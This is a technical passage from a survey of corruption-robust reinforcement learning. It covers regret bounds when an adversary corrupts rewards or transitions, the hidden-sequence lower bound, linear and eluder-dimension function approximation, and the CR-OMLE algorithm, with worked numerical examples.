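Regret of order √K is the price of preparing for arbitrary rewards. If the uncorrupted rewards make one action clearly better in each state, the learner can do much better. The gap Δ(s, a) is the reward that the learner loses by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Without corruption, the regret U then grows only logarithmically with K. Jin and Luo's algorithm, for known transitions, has regret on the corrupted benchmark of order

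U + √(U × C_r).

The algorithm does not need to know C_r or the gaps, and its regret never exceeds the order of √(HSAK), up to logarithms.

The proof bounds the regret from both sides. Its main steps are easiest to follow in a bandit where every wrong action has the same gap Δ. Let N be the expected number of wrong choices. A suitable penalty guarantees that the regret is at most √(cN), where c is of order A log K, so a learner that rarely chooses wrongly has little regret from noise. On the other hand, each wrong choice loses Δ in uncorrupted rewards. Corruption can shift the learner's total and the best action's total by at most C_r each, so the regret is at least ΔN − 2C_r. Solving this for N and substituting it into the first bound gives

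regret² ≤ (c/Δ) × (regret + 2C_r).

With U = c/Δ, this quadratic inequality implies that the regret is at most U + √(2UC_r).

Extending the first bound to MDPs took most of the work. Jin and Luo replace the entropy penalty with one built from square roots of q(s, a) and of the probability of taking any other action in the same state. Their U is

HSA log K/Δ_min + H²(H³ + A) × Σ log K/Δ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all wrong actions in all states and Δ_min is the smallest gap. For unknown transitions and bandit feedback, Li and colleagues proved a bound of the same form in 2026, with

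U = H²S⁴A log²K/Δ_min

and an additional term that grows only with log²K. An earlier bound by Dann and co-authors has a U that is smaller by a factor of S²/H². Li and colleagues accept the larger U in exchange for regret that also shrinks when the rewards vary little or the best policy's total loss is small. Both Jin and Luo and Li and colleagues assume that the best action in each state is unique.

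With H = 10, S = 100, A = 10, all gaps equal to 0.1 and a million episodes, U is about 10^10 for known transitions and about 2 × 10^14 for unknown ones, but regret cannot exceed 10^7. The bounds that use U describe how regret eventually grows, and at this scale only the worst-case bounds of order √K are informative.

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved that in a bandit an adversary can force regret of order A/Δ + √(A × C_r/Δ), up to a ceiling of √(AK). A bandit is an MDP with one state, so no algorithm for MDPs can improve on the square-root corruption term in general. Ito's adversary narrows the gap between the best action and the others without closing it. With A = 10, Δ = 0.2 and a corruption budget of 1,000, it reduces the gap to about 0.045 for 5,000 episodes, using about 780 of the budget. Finding the best of ten actions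 at that gap takes on the order of 10/0.045², or 5,000, episodes. The learner loses 0.045 on most of them, about 220 in total, which is roughly √(10 × 1,000/0.2).

A refined version of the algorithm by Jin and colleagues handles both kinds of corruption and has regret of order U + √(U × C_r) + C_p. Transition corruption adds its full amount, C_p, to this bound, while reward corruption, C_r, appears only under a square root.

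### Measuring against the true rewards

Ito's attack causes far more regret on the clean benchmark. Each of the roughly 5,000 wrong choices adds the true gap of 0.2 to the regret instead of 0.045, for a total of about 1,000, which is the adversary's whole budget. The total matches the budget in general because the learner makes about A/Δ′² wrong choices at the narrowed gap Δ′ = √(ΔA/C_r), and multiplying this by Δ gives exactly C_r.

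When only rewards are corrupted, the two regrets in the conversion based on the simulation lemma differ by at most 2C_r, because corruption can change the total reward of the comparison policy and that of the learner by at most C_r each.

For known transitions, the clean regret is therefore at most of order √(HSAK) + C_r. With gaps, it is at most of order U + C_r, because √(U × C_r) is at most the average of U and C_r.

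No learner can avoid the C_r term on the clean benchmark, because even a weak adversary can make all choices look alike until its budget runs out. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions and the budget and sees every reward. In the three-state example, let the good state have reward 1 per step and the bad state 0 in one world, and the reverse in another. The adversary sets both rewards to 1/2 at each of the four remaining steps. This uses 2 units of its budget per episode, so the budget lasts for C_r/2 episodes. The learner's expected clean regret in the two worlds adds up to 2 per episode, so its total over these episodes, averaged over the two worlds, is C_r/2. The same episodes add no regret on the corrupted benchmark, because every policy earns 2 in each of them.

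Reward corruption therefore adds little regret only on the corrupted benchmark, which is the right one if the rewards really changed but not if they were misreported. Suppose the adversary swaps the rewards of the good and bad states in 600 of 1,000 episodes. Going right then earns 2,200 on the altered rewards and going left earns 1,800, so a learner that always goes right has no regret on the corrupted benchmark and a regret of 2,000 on the clean one. If the swaps were real, the learner did as well as any fixed policy could, but if a faulty sensor produced them, it earned 1,000 when it could have earned 3,000.

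Ito makes the same distinction. A shop that sells more during a festival keeps the money, so its pricing algorithm should count those sales. An advertiser gains nothing from fraudulent clicks, so an algorithm that learned to attract them could have low regret measured with the corrupted rewards while wasting the advertiser's budget.

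## Transitions corrupted without a limit: regret exponential in the horizon

An adversary that can rewrite the transitions in every episode can force regret that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. It does not need to know the learner's actions or algorithm, because it can choose the transitions by tossing coins before the first episode. In this section, regret is measured on the corrupted benchmark and, unless stated otherwise, against the best fixed Markov policy. S again counts each state once, even if it can occur at every step.

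### One policy, many occupancy measures

The methods for corrupted rewards rely on each policy having the same occupancy measure in every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that this fails when the transitions change. In the three-state example, "always left" puts the learner in the good state with probability 3/4 in an ordinary episode and 1/4 in an episode with reversed odds. The value of a policy in episode k is still the sum of occupancy times reward, but both factors depend on k, so the sum of the reward tables no longer determines which policy is best.

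Averaging the transitions does not help either. Suppose a hidden coin toss in each episode decides which of two middle states leads to a prize. The left action always goes to that state, and the right action always goes to the other. Averaged over the coin tosses, each action leads to each middle state half the time, and each middle state leads to the prize half the time. Every policy is therefore worth 1/2 in the average process, but in the actual episodes "always left" wins the prize every time and "always right" never does.

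### The hidden sequence

The standard lower-bound construction uses this trick at every step. The version of Schlisselberg and colleagues, restated here with rewards, has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a secret sequence of actions a₁, …, a_H that is the same in every episode. For every step of every episode, the adversary tosses a coin to decide which state is good and which is bad. The learner sees which state it is in, but not whether that state is good or bad. It begins each episode in the good state.

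- In the good state at step h, action a_h leads to the good state of the next step, and every other action leads to the bad one.
- In the bad state, every action leads to the bad state of the next step.
- At the last step, taking a_H in the good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. Anything else gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2.

The comparison policy plays a_h at step h in both states. It is a Markov policy, and it collects the higher average reward in every episode.

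The states the learner passes through contain no information about the secret sequence. The next state is the good one if the learner has followed the sequence so far, and the bad one otherwise. Either way, it is s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, independently of the earlier states. The table shows two episodes in which the secret sequence begins with left, right.

| | Good state at steps 1, 2, 3 | First two actions | States the learner sees | Still on the sequence? |
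|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | s₁, s₂, s₁ | left, left | s₁, s₂, s₂ | No |
| Episode 2 | s₁, s₂, s₂ | left, right | s₁, s₂, s₂ | Yes |

Only the final reward is informative, and it depends only on whether the whole sequence was correct. A sequence with one wrong action looks the same as a sequence with twenty. The learner therefore faces a bandit with A^H arms, one for each sequence. With N = A^H, and a reward of 1 at stake instead of H, the rough calculation for uncorrupted problems gives a total loss of order √(NK). If K is smaller than N, the adversary can make the advantage as large as 1/2 and the learner still will not find the sequence in time. The regret is therefore at least of order

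min(√(A^H K), K).

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved the first bound of this kind, for two actions. Two strings of H bits, X and Y, define each process. X stays fixed, and the adversary redraws Y at random in every episode to determine which state continues the path to the reward. The correct action at step h is the bit x_h in state 0 and the opposite bit in state 1. Their bound is of order min(√(2^H K), K). It applies to every algorithm, including those whose choices depend on everything they have seen in the episode, whereas the exponential bound for action elimination applied only to learners that choose uniformly among the remaining actions.

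With A = 2 and H = 20 there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 sequences. Suppose the secret sequence always gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, with no noise. The learner does best to try a new sequence in each episode until it finds the secret one. Over a million episodes, its average regret is then about 523,000 out of a possible 1,000,000. If the labels stayed the same in all episodes, an optimistic learner that knew the process was deterministic would fail in at most 78 episodes, because it would learn about at least one new state-action pair from each failure, and there are 78 pairs. With noisy rewards, √(A^H K) is larger than K after a million episodes, so a regret bound of that size is no better than the trivial bound of K.

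### A matching upper bound

Schlisselberg and colleagues add the number of states to the lower bound. They divide the states into S/2 pairs, each with its own secret sequence, and give each pair 2K/S of the episodes. What the learner finds out about one pair does not help with the others, so the regret adds up to

(S/2) × √(A^H × 2K/S) = √(A^H SK/2).

The algorithm for the upper bound keeps a probability for each of the A^(HS) deterministic Markov policies and draws one policy per episode. It then finds all the policies that would have taken the same actions in the states it visited. If the transitions are deterministic, these policies would all have followed the same path and received the same rewards, so the algorithm can update all of them from one episode. It divides the episode's total loss by the combined probability of these policies, which makes the loss estimates unbiased.

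This grouping is the reason the bound contains A^H and not the number of policies. With S = 2, A = 2 and H = 20 there are 2^40 policies, about a trillion, but in any one episode they produce at most 2^20 different action sequences. The number of policies enters only through its logarithm. With learning rate η, the regret is at most

HS ln A/η + ηKA^H H²/2,

and the best η gives H√(2HSA^H K ln A). Apart from powers of H and logarithms, the regret of the best algorithm is therefore √(A^H SK).

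An adversary can force exponential regret without using many different processes. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows this for Markov games, in which a second player's actions also influence the transitions. The rules of the game are fixed, but an opponent who changes its policy changes the transitions the learner experiences. An opponent who picks one of only H Markov policies at random in each episode can force regret of order min(K, 2^H)/H, even though the learner sees the opponent's actions. A single policy is enough if it can depend on the history of the episode. In that construction, the opponent's action only specifies the next state, so the learner gains no extra information by seeing it.

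### What the learner sees after the episode

The exponential regret disappears if, after each episode, the learner sees that episode's full transition function, including where the actions it did not take would have led. The next table gives Schlisselberg and colleagues' results for each combination of feedback, with arbitrary rewards and transitions in every episode. It omits constants, and in the last two rows also logarithms and powers of H.

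| Rewards the learner sees | Transitions the learner sees | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³SK ln A) | √(H³SK ln A) |
| Only those on its path | All | √(H³SAK) | √(H³S²AK ln A) |
| All | Only those on its path | √(A^(H−1) SK) | √(A^H SK) |
| Only those on its path | Only those on its path | √(A^H SK) | √(A^H SK) |

The upper bound in the third row follows from the fourth, since the learner can ignore the additional rewards.

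Transition feedback matters because a learner that sees the full transition function can find all but the last action of the hidden sequence after one episode. At every step before the last, it can identify the good state as the one where the actions don't all lead to the same place. At the last step, the good state is the one that the preceding bad state never leads to. Once the learner knows the good states, it can read off the first H − 1 actions. Only A possible sequences then remain, which is 2 instead of about a million.

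A learner that knows an episode's transitions can compute how likely each policy was to reach each state-action pair. A reward seen at one pair then provides evidence about every policy that could have reached it, even by a different route. This replaces A^H with SA in the algorithm's regret bound. With S = A = 2, H = 20 and a million episodes, the bounds in the first row are about 105,000, and those in the second row are 179,000 and 211,000. The maximum possible regret is 20 million.

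The lower bounds in the first two rows hold even if the learner knows all the transition functions in advance. Changing transitions still increase the regret then, because the adversary can set up HS separate bandit problems, one for each state and step, and give each its own block of episodes. With bandit rewards, this raises the regret by at least a factor of √H compared with known, fixed transitions.

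Seeing all the rewards, by contrast, hardly helps the learner. In the third row, the adversary can leave the rewards unchanged and reveal them, as long as it keeps the labels of the two states fixed at the last step. For example, s₁ could always have a higher reward than s₂. Fixing the labels makes the hidden sequence one action shorter and reduces the bound by a factor of √A.

### Enough data, too much computation

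An earlier hardness result concerns a different obstacle, computation. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) studies a learner that sees all losses and transitions. Such a learner can treat every policy as an expert, compute after each episode how each would have done, and shift its probabilities towards the better ones. This gives the regret in the first row of the table, which is polynomial in H. But with S = 2, A = 2 and H = 20, the learner has to maintain about a trillion probabilities, one for each policy.

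Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm with low regret would also solve learning parity with noise, a problem whose difficulty cryptographers rely on. The learner receives labeled strings of n bits. Each label shows whether the bits in some unknown subset of positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some labels are wrong. The learner must predict the labels nearly as well as the best subset would, and the best known method takes time exponential in n/log n.

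In the reduction, each string becomes an episode with two rows of states. The learner's row shows whether the sum of the bits selected so far is odd or even, so a policy corresponds to a subset of positions. The string's label sets the losses at the end of the two rows. Finding a good policy is then as hard as finding a good subset, even though the learner sees everything.

This result requires an adversary that controls both the transitions and the losses. If the losses come from a fixed distribution and the learner sees the transitions before it chooses its path, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that competes even with the best path in each episode. The hidden sequence construction needs much less adversarial control, since the rewards can be fixed and known. It also works against a learner with unlimited computing power, because the data do not contain the information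 the learner needs.

### Comparison policies with memory

When transitions change between episodes, a policy that remembers the path can do better than every Markov policy. Suppose a coin toss sends the learner through state 1 or state 2, whatever it does, and then to state 3. In state 3, the action "left" earns a reward of 1 if the path went through state 1, and "right" earns it if the path went through state 2. A Markov policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so it earns the reward half the time on average, while a policy that remembers the path can earn it every time.

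Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, determine the regret against policies with memory. The upper and lower bounds are both of order

√((SA)^H K).

The number of states now also has H in the exponent, because a policy with memory can react differently to every sequence of states. With S = A = 2 and H = 20, this bound falls below K only after about 1.1 trillion episodes, compared with about two million for √(A^H SK).

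Feedback on transitions does not remove the exponential regret against these policies. Liu and colleagues consider an opponent who reveals its whole policy after each episode. The regret against Markov policies is then at most of order √(H⁴S²AK), but against policies with memory it can be as large as min(K, 2^H), even if the opponent plays only deterministic Markov policies. The reason may be that a learner needs evidence about every choice a policy makes, even when it sees the opponent's whole policy. A deterministic Markov policy makes HS choices, one for each state and step, while a policy with memory makes one for every possible history, and the number of histories is exponential in H.

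### An easier benchmark in games

Researchers who study Markov games have avoided the exponential bound by comparing the learner with a weaker benchmark. Tian and colleagues, whose learner cannot see the opponent's actions, use the minimax value of the game, which is the reward that the best policy can guarantee against any opponent. They achieve regret of order K^(2/3), with no exponential factor. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improves this to H^(3/2) × S√(AK), where S counts a state separately for each step, although its algorithm is not computationally efficient. Its benchmark is also stricter, because in each state it assumes the worst only among the choices that the opponent actually made there in some episode.

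The hidden sequence no longer makes the problem hard under this benchmark. Each state at each later step is bad in about half of the episodes, and the benchmark is computed for the worst case, so it equals only the ordinary average reward of 1/2. A learner that never finds the sequence earns as much and has no regret, whereas under the original benchmark it loses ε in every episode. The easier benchmark is reasonable for a player who wants to be safe against any opponent, but it does not measure how well the player exploits a regularity shared by all the episodes.

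### Adversarial transitions at a few steps

An adversary that controls only a few steps of each episode can do much less damage. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. Bounds in terms of C_p guarantee nothing in this situation, so their model allows arbitrary transitions at Λ known steps and a fixed, unknown transition rule at the others. The losses may be arbitrary at every step.

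The algorithms of Schlisselberg and colleagues divide the occupancy measure into a part that stays the same across episodes and a part that changes. In the three-state example, suppose the adversary controls only the first step. Under "always left", the probability of being in the good state at step 3 is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of being there given that the first left led to the good state, which is 1 in every episode. The second is the probability that the first left leads to the good state, which is 3/4 or 1/4 depending on the episode. The learner can optimise over quantities of the first kind, which they call conditioned occupancy measures. It treats the second factor as part of the changing loss and estimates the product from what it observes.

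With several adversarial steps, the learner has to distinguish all the combinations of states and actions that can occur at them, so the regret is exponential in Λ. Against policies with memory, the main term is

HS^Λ √(KSA^(Λ+1)).

If the adversarial steps are consecutive, it falls to H√(KS^(Λ+2) A^(Λ+1)) according to the theorem, although the abstract states a bound that is smaller by √S. Against Markov policies, consecutive steps allow

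H√(KS³A^(Λ+1)),

where S no longer has Λ in its exponent. All these bounds also contain the terms H³S²A and H²S√(AK), which do not depend on Λ.

The exponent of A cannot be smaller, because an adversary that corrupts Λ consecutive steps can hide a sequence of Λ + 1 actions (the Λ transitions it controls lie between them), and this forces regret of order √(A^(Λ+1) K). With S = A = 2, H = 20, Λ = 2 and a million episodes, the three terms of the Markov bound add up to about 1.4 million out of a possible 20 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The term with Λ contributes only 160,000.

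If the learner does not know which steps are adversarial, it can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps and use a bandit algorithm to choose among the copies. For H = 20 and Λ = 2 there are 190 copies. Each copy learns only from the episodes it controls, so the learner has to give every copy a minimum share of the episodes, which adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the regret. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this rate is optimal.

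### From unlimited corruption to a budget

Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √K + C_p, which connects the exponential bound to the case of fixed transitions. They define C_p as the distance from the fixed transition rule that best fits the sequence of episodes, so the definition does not require specifying a true process. If the learner does not know C_p, a general reduction gives the same regret up to logarithmic factors.

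The linear term arises because the loss estimates can be too high. The learner divides each observed loss by an upper estimate u of the probability of visiting the state. In an episode with transition corruption c_p(k), the true probability can exceed u by up to c_p(k), and the estimated loss is then too high by up to c_p(k)/u. For a rarely visited state, this error can be large enough to make the best policy look bad. Subtracting a bonus of the same size would correct the error and add only about c_p(k) to the regret, because the learner visits the state with probability at most about u.

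The learner does not know c_p(k), however, so Jin and colleagues have it apply the bonuses up front. They group the values of u into ranges in which u varies by at most a factor of 2. For each state and range, the learner subtracts a bonus of 4H/u in the first C_p/(2H) episodes in which u falls in that range. No episode can contribute more than 2H to C_p, so these bonuses together cover all the errors in that range, whenever they occur.

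The hidden sequence shows that a linear term is unavoidable. Suppose that in the uncorrupted process every action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the final reward is 1/2 on average whatever the learner does. All policies then earn the same in the uncorrupted episodes. The adversary uses the hidden sequence in M episodes and leaves the other K − M alone, so all the regret comes from those M episodes and is at least of order

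min(M, √(A^H M)).

As long as M ≤ A^H, the minimum is M, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of corrupted episodes, even if the learner knows which episodes they are. With A = 2, H = 20 and M = 100,000, the noiseless version gives an average regret of about 95,000.

The adversary can use its budget more efficiently by hiding only n actions, with n just large enough that A^n ≥ 2M. This refinement is a calculation, not a published theorem. After the nth action, the learner enters a state that pays 1 at each of the remaining H − n steps or one that pays nothing, and it stays there. In the uncorrupted process it enters each with probability 1/2. Each corrupted transition is certain where the uncorrupted one is a coin toss, so it adds 1 to C_p, and a corrupted episode adds n. A learner that tries a new sequence each time still fails in about three quarters of the M episodes or more,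 so the regret is at least about

(3/4) × (H − n) × M = (3/4) × (H − n) × C_p/n.

With H = 100, A = 2 and M = 500, ten hidden actions are enough. The adversary uses 5,000 units of C_p and causes regret of about 34,000. Since n grows only with the logarithm of M, the regret is of order H × C_p up to a logarithmic factor. The corruption term in the full bound of Jin and colleagues is of order HS⁴A × C_p, so its factor H is nearly necessary, but this construction does not show that the factor S⁴A is.

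The linear growth ends once M exceeds A^H, which is small when episodes are short. With A = 2 and H = 5, there are only 32 action sequences. If S = 2 and the adversary corrupts every one of a million episodes, the algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues still has regret of at most about 105,000, out of a possible 5 million. A bound linear in C_p would give no guarantee in this case.

### Transitions against rewards

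The next table compares reward corruption with transition corruption for a process with two actions and two states at each step, a weak adversary, and a learner that sees only its own path. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an episode's total reward is at most H. The table gives the number of episodes after which the average regret per episode is 1% of H, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first column of results uses the upper bound HS√(AK) for fixed, unknown transitions, with S = 2H because the bound counts states separately for each step. The second uses the lower bound √(A^H K) for corrupted transitions.

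| Steps per episode | Enough if the adversary rewrites every reward | Necessary if the adversary rewrites every transition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 million | 100,000 |
| 20 | 32 million | 26 million |
| 40 | 128 million | 7 trillion |

At ten and twenty steps the second number is smaller than the first, so these bounds do not show which kind of corruption is worse. At forty steps the second is more than 50,000 times as large. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the first number by four, but it squares the number of sequences the learner has to try in the second. The adversary can achieve this without corrupting rewards, though the number of sequences is then smaller by a factor of A.

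Regret can grow exponentially in the horizon because each reward is evidence about fewer policies when the adversary changes the transitions between episodes. If the transitions are fixed, each policy has the same chance of reaching a given state in every episode, so a reward seen there is evidence about all the policies that lead to that state. If the adversary redraws the transitions, the learner cannot tell which other policies would have reached the state in that episode, so the reward is evidence only about the policies that would have taken the same actions along the same path.

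## Corruption in linear and general function approximation

Lower bounds that grow with S × A apply to learners that treat every state-action pair as unrelated to the others. A learner whose states are camera images or medical records rarely sees the same state twice, so it must generalise across states. Generalising also spreads corruption, because one false observation changes the estimates for pairs the learner has never tried. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary in this section is strong, the learner knows the corruption budget, and regret is measured on the clean benchmark.

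### Directions instead of pairs

In a linear MDP, every state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers. At each step h, the rewards and transitions are linear in it:

r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ and p_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩.

The brackets denote the inner product, and the learner does not know the vectors θ_h and μ_h(s′). Whatever values the learner assigns to the next states, the reward plus the expected next value equals ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, with the same vector w for every state and action. The learner therefore needs only d numbers per step to value every action in every state, even if there are infinitely many states. A tabular problem is the special case d = SA, in which each state-action pair's feature vector has a 1 in that pair's position and 0 elsewhere.

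As in linear bandits, the hiding argument needs only d pairs with feature vectors of this kind, and the learner must test each direction enough times to exhaust the corruption budget. Additional pairs require no further tests. For example, if an action's feature vector lies halfway between those of actions 1 and 2, its value is the average of their values, so a learner that has tested both does not need to test it.

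The four-state process of Ye and colleagues, which hides one best action among d at each step, fits into a linear MDP with d + 3 features. Each action in x₁ gets a feature of its own, and so does each of the states x₀, x₂ and x₃, where the action makes no difference. The unknown vectors μ_h encode which action is best at step h. In terms of the feature dimension D = d + 3, the lower bound becomes

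(H − 2)(D − 4)C_step/64,

which is of order HdC_step. With ten actions the process has 40 state-action pairs but only 13 features.

The adversary's corruptions can violate the linear structure. Suppose actions 1 and 2 each succeed with probability 1/4. Linearity then implies that the action halfway between them also succeeds with probability 1/4, but the adversary raises this to 3/4 whenever the learner tries it. No linear model fits the resulting data. The learner can detect the corruption but cannot tell which of the three actions is corrupted. The lower bound does not require violating linearity, because its adversary makes all actions in x₁ look equally bad, which is possible in a linear MDP.

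Corruption of this kind includes ordinary modelling error. If the best linear model is wrong by up to ε in each of K episodes, the errors count as corruption of up to εK, even without an adversary.

### Why a larger bonus is not enough

In the tabular case, a bonus of order C/n protects the learner. Wei and colleagues give an example with d = 1 where the natural counterpart for linear problems fails. In each round the learner chooses between two actions with features x and −x, and the reward is the chosen feature times an unknown number w, whose true value is 1. In the first C rounds x is 1, and the adversary generates the rewards as if w were −1. After that, x is a small ε and the rewards are correct.

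Least-squares regression weights each observation by x², so one early observation outweighs 1/ε² later ones. The estimate of w stays negative for about C/ε² rounds, and in each the learner picks the wrong sign and loses 2ε. A larger bonus doesn't help, because both actions always have the same bonus. With a million rounds, C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the estimate stays negative until the end. The learner loses about 20,000, of which only about 200 comes from the corrupted rounds. Choosing ε = √(C/K) gives regret of order √(CK) over K rounds.

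The upper bound for this approach has the same rate. Corruptions c₁, c₂, … can cause a regression error of up to √(Σ c_k²) relative to the learner's uncertainty, which is at most √C if no single corruption exceeds 1. The factor multiplying the bonus must increase by that amount in every round. Over K rounds, the bonuses add up to about √(dK) times this common factor, which gives √(dCK).

Wei and colleagues give two algorithms for linear MDPs. Both run inside COBE, so they do not need to know C, but they assume a weak adversary. The efficient one uses regression with enlarged bonuses and has regret of order √((1 + C)K), leaving out d, H and logarithms. The other has regret of order √K + C, but its dependence on d is poor and it uses a clipping technique with no known efficient implementation. With a million episodes and C = 100, the two expressions are about 10,000 and 1,100. The gap is largest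 when the adversary concentrates its corruption in a few episodes. If the corruption is spread evenly, as with modelling error, the corruption term in the efficient algorithm's bound, √(K Σ c_k²), equals the total corruption, and both algorithms have regret of order √K + C.

### Weighting by uncertainty

The example fails because the most influential observations come when the learner knows least. Uncertainty weighting reduces their influence. Let U_k be the learner's uncertainty about the direction it tests in episode k, calculated from the weighted data so far. After n observations in the same direction, each with full weight, U_k is about 1/√n. The new observation gets the weight

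w_k = min(1, α/U_k),

where α is smaller the larger the budget. An observation in a little-explored direction therefore counts for less, whether or not it is corrupted.

In the example, if α = 1/C = 0.01 and the sum of squared features starts at 1, the 100 corrupted observations have a total weight of about 1.25 instead of 100. The learner recovers after 12,500 further rounds, and its regret is about 450 instead of 20,000.

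In a one-step linear problem, a corruption of size c_k shifts the estimate, relative to the uncertainty, by at most w_k × U_k × c_k ≤ α × c_k, so the whole budget C shifts it by at most αC. Noise alone contributes about √d. Choosing α = √d/C makes the corruption bound match the noise, and the loss in each episode is then of order √d × U_k.

The sum of w_k × U_k² over all episodes is at most about d, up to a logarithm, because each observation reduces the uncertainty that later ones face. In episodes with full weight, the uncertainties therefore add up to at most √(dK), and the regret is of order d√K. In the others w_k × U_k² equals αU_k, so the uncertainties add up to at most d/α = √d × C, and the regret is of order dC. The total is

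d√K + dC.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) extended this method to MDPs in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They credit He and co-authors with the method for linear contextual bandits, which are one-step problems whose available actions change from round to round. In the MDP version, the learner works backwards from the last step, estimates the values at each step by weighted regression, and adds a bonus at every state-action pair. If the rewards of an episode add up to at most 1, the corruption term for a linear MDP is of order HdC_step. The algorithm is efficient whenever the learner can solve the weighted regression, which is weighted least squares in the linear case.

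The weighted method is efficient and has an additive regret bound, a combination that Wei and colleagues had left open, and it works against a strong adversary. However, the learner must know the corruption budget. Against a weak adversary, running the method inside COBE should remove this requirement, because the method's regret bound has the form that COBE needs.

The corruption term of Ye, Xiong and colleagues also matches the lower bound, although they measure corruption differently. They use the largest change in the expected value of any function between 0 and 1, which for transitions is the total variation distance. Disguising the best action once in the four-state process counts as 1/2 in this measure instead of 2, so the adversary can disguise four times as many tries with the same nominal budget. The lower bound is therefore still of order HdC_step, with a constant four times as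 large.

More recent papers on one-step problems treat the additive rate as the target. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes d√K + dC as optimal and aims for similar robustness under heavy-tailed noise. When the uncorrupted rewards change from round to round, the earlier bound against a strong adversary was √(d³K) + dC, which has an extra √d in the first term. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) obtained nearly optimal regret in this setting.

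### The eluder dimension

For nonlinear function classes, the eluder dimension replaces d. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in 2013. It measures how many times observations can surprise a learner that knows the class but not which function in it is the true one.

A state-action pair z is ε-dependent on a set of earlier pairs if every two functions in the class whose squared differences on the earlier pairs sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at z. Otherwise z is ε-independent of the earlier pairs, and testing it can still reveal something new about the true function. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of the pairs before it.

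Up to logarithmic factors, the dimension is about SA in a tabular problem, because the values at some state-action pairs don't determine the value at any other. It is about d in a linear problem, because candidate functions that agree in d linearly independent directions agree everywhere. For quadratic functions of d features, it is of order d².

With a quadratic function class, regret can scale as d² times the corruption budget, although the following calculation is not a published theorem. Suppose there is one action for every pair of features i and j, and its feature vector has 1/√2 in positions i and j and 0 elsewhere. The function 2φ_iφ_j then equals 1 for that action and 0 for the others. Each of the d(d − 1)/2 actions could therefore be the only good one, so the hiding argument applies to all of them. With d = 20 and C = 50, there are 190 actions, and the average regret is at least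 189 × 51/2, or about 4,800. With 20 orthogonal actions and linear rewards, the same bound is about 480.

Bounds based on the eluder dimension can also be far larger than the regret that corruption causes. Suppose one of 1,024 actions is good, and ten other actions encode its index in binary, each giving a reward of 1/2 or 0. The eluder dimension is at least 1,023, because the learner could test the 1,024 actions one by one. But a learner that plays each of the ten coding actions 101 times and takes the majority reward for each can identify the good action despite 50 corrupted episodes. Its regret is at most 1,010, whereas searching for the good action directly incurs regret of about 26,000. The eluder dimension is therefore a necessary factor for some classes, including linear ones, but not for all.

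Upper bounds in terms of the eluder dimension apply to a wide range of classes. Ye, Xiong and colleagues prove regret of order

√(KH × dim × ln N) + C_step × dim,

where dim is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps and N measures the size of the class. The class must be rich enough that the reward plus the expected next value always lies in it, whatever values the learner assigns to the next states. Wei and colleagues cover a broader family, MDPs with a low Bellman-eluder dimension, which measures how often the one-step errors of value estimates can surprise the learner. Their regret there is of order √((1 + C)K), from an algorithm that is not efficient. They left open whether √K + C is possible, and Ye, Xiong and colleagues do not settle this for the whole family.

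### Learning the transitions themselves: CR-OMLE

CR-OMLE, from the 2024 paper by Ye and colleagues, estimates the transition probabilities, whereas the previous methods estimate values. The learner starts with a class of candidate models. After each episode it keeps every model whose weighted likelihood is close to the highest. It then picks the remaining model whose best policy has the highest expected reward, and follows that policy. The weights follow the same rule as before, but uncertainty at a state-action pair is now measured by how far the remaining models can differ there in total variation distance.

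The regret is of order

H log B × √(K × ED × log|M|) + C_step × H × ED,

where |M| is the number of models and ED is the eluder dimension with total variation as the measure of difference. Ye and colleagues define dependence as a condition on some two models, but taken literally this would make every pair dependent, because a model never differs from itself. Their proofs use the condition for all pairs of models. For linear MDPs ED is at most of order d, up to a logarithm, which gives the corruption term HdC_step. The lower bound uses the same adversary, budget and reward scale, so here the match is complete up to logarithms.

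The upper and lower bounds also match if the adversary has a single budget B for all H steps. The adversary can then use at most B on any one step, so the upper bound becomes HdB. The four-state process with an added safe action gives a lower bound of the same order.

CR-OMLE requires that the learner know the rewards and that only transitions be corrupted. It also requires that the probability of any transition differ between a candidate model and the true model by a factor of at most B, the number that appears in the bound. B is 3 in the four-state process. It would be infinite in the tree or the combination lock, because the candidate models there disagree about which transitions are possible.

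The adversary must also choose next states that are possible in the clean process, and its corruption is measured in probability ratios. Both rules are needed because an observation that is almost impossible under a model can change that model's log-likelihood by an enormous amount. Measuring corruption in ratios limits this effect to the size of the corruption times the distance between the models. The bound is therefore weak against attacks on rare events, which count as far more corruption in ratios than in total variation.

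The size of the model class M also matters. If the learner knows nothing about the vectors μ_h(s′), each next state adds d unknown numbers at each step, so log|M| grows in proportion to the number of states. Estimating values avoids this growth. Searching through all the models is also slow, and Ye and colleagues suggest training several models from different random seeds and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

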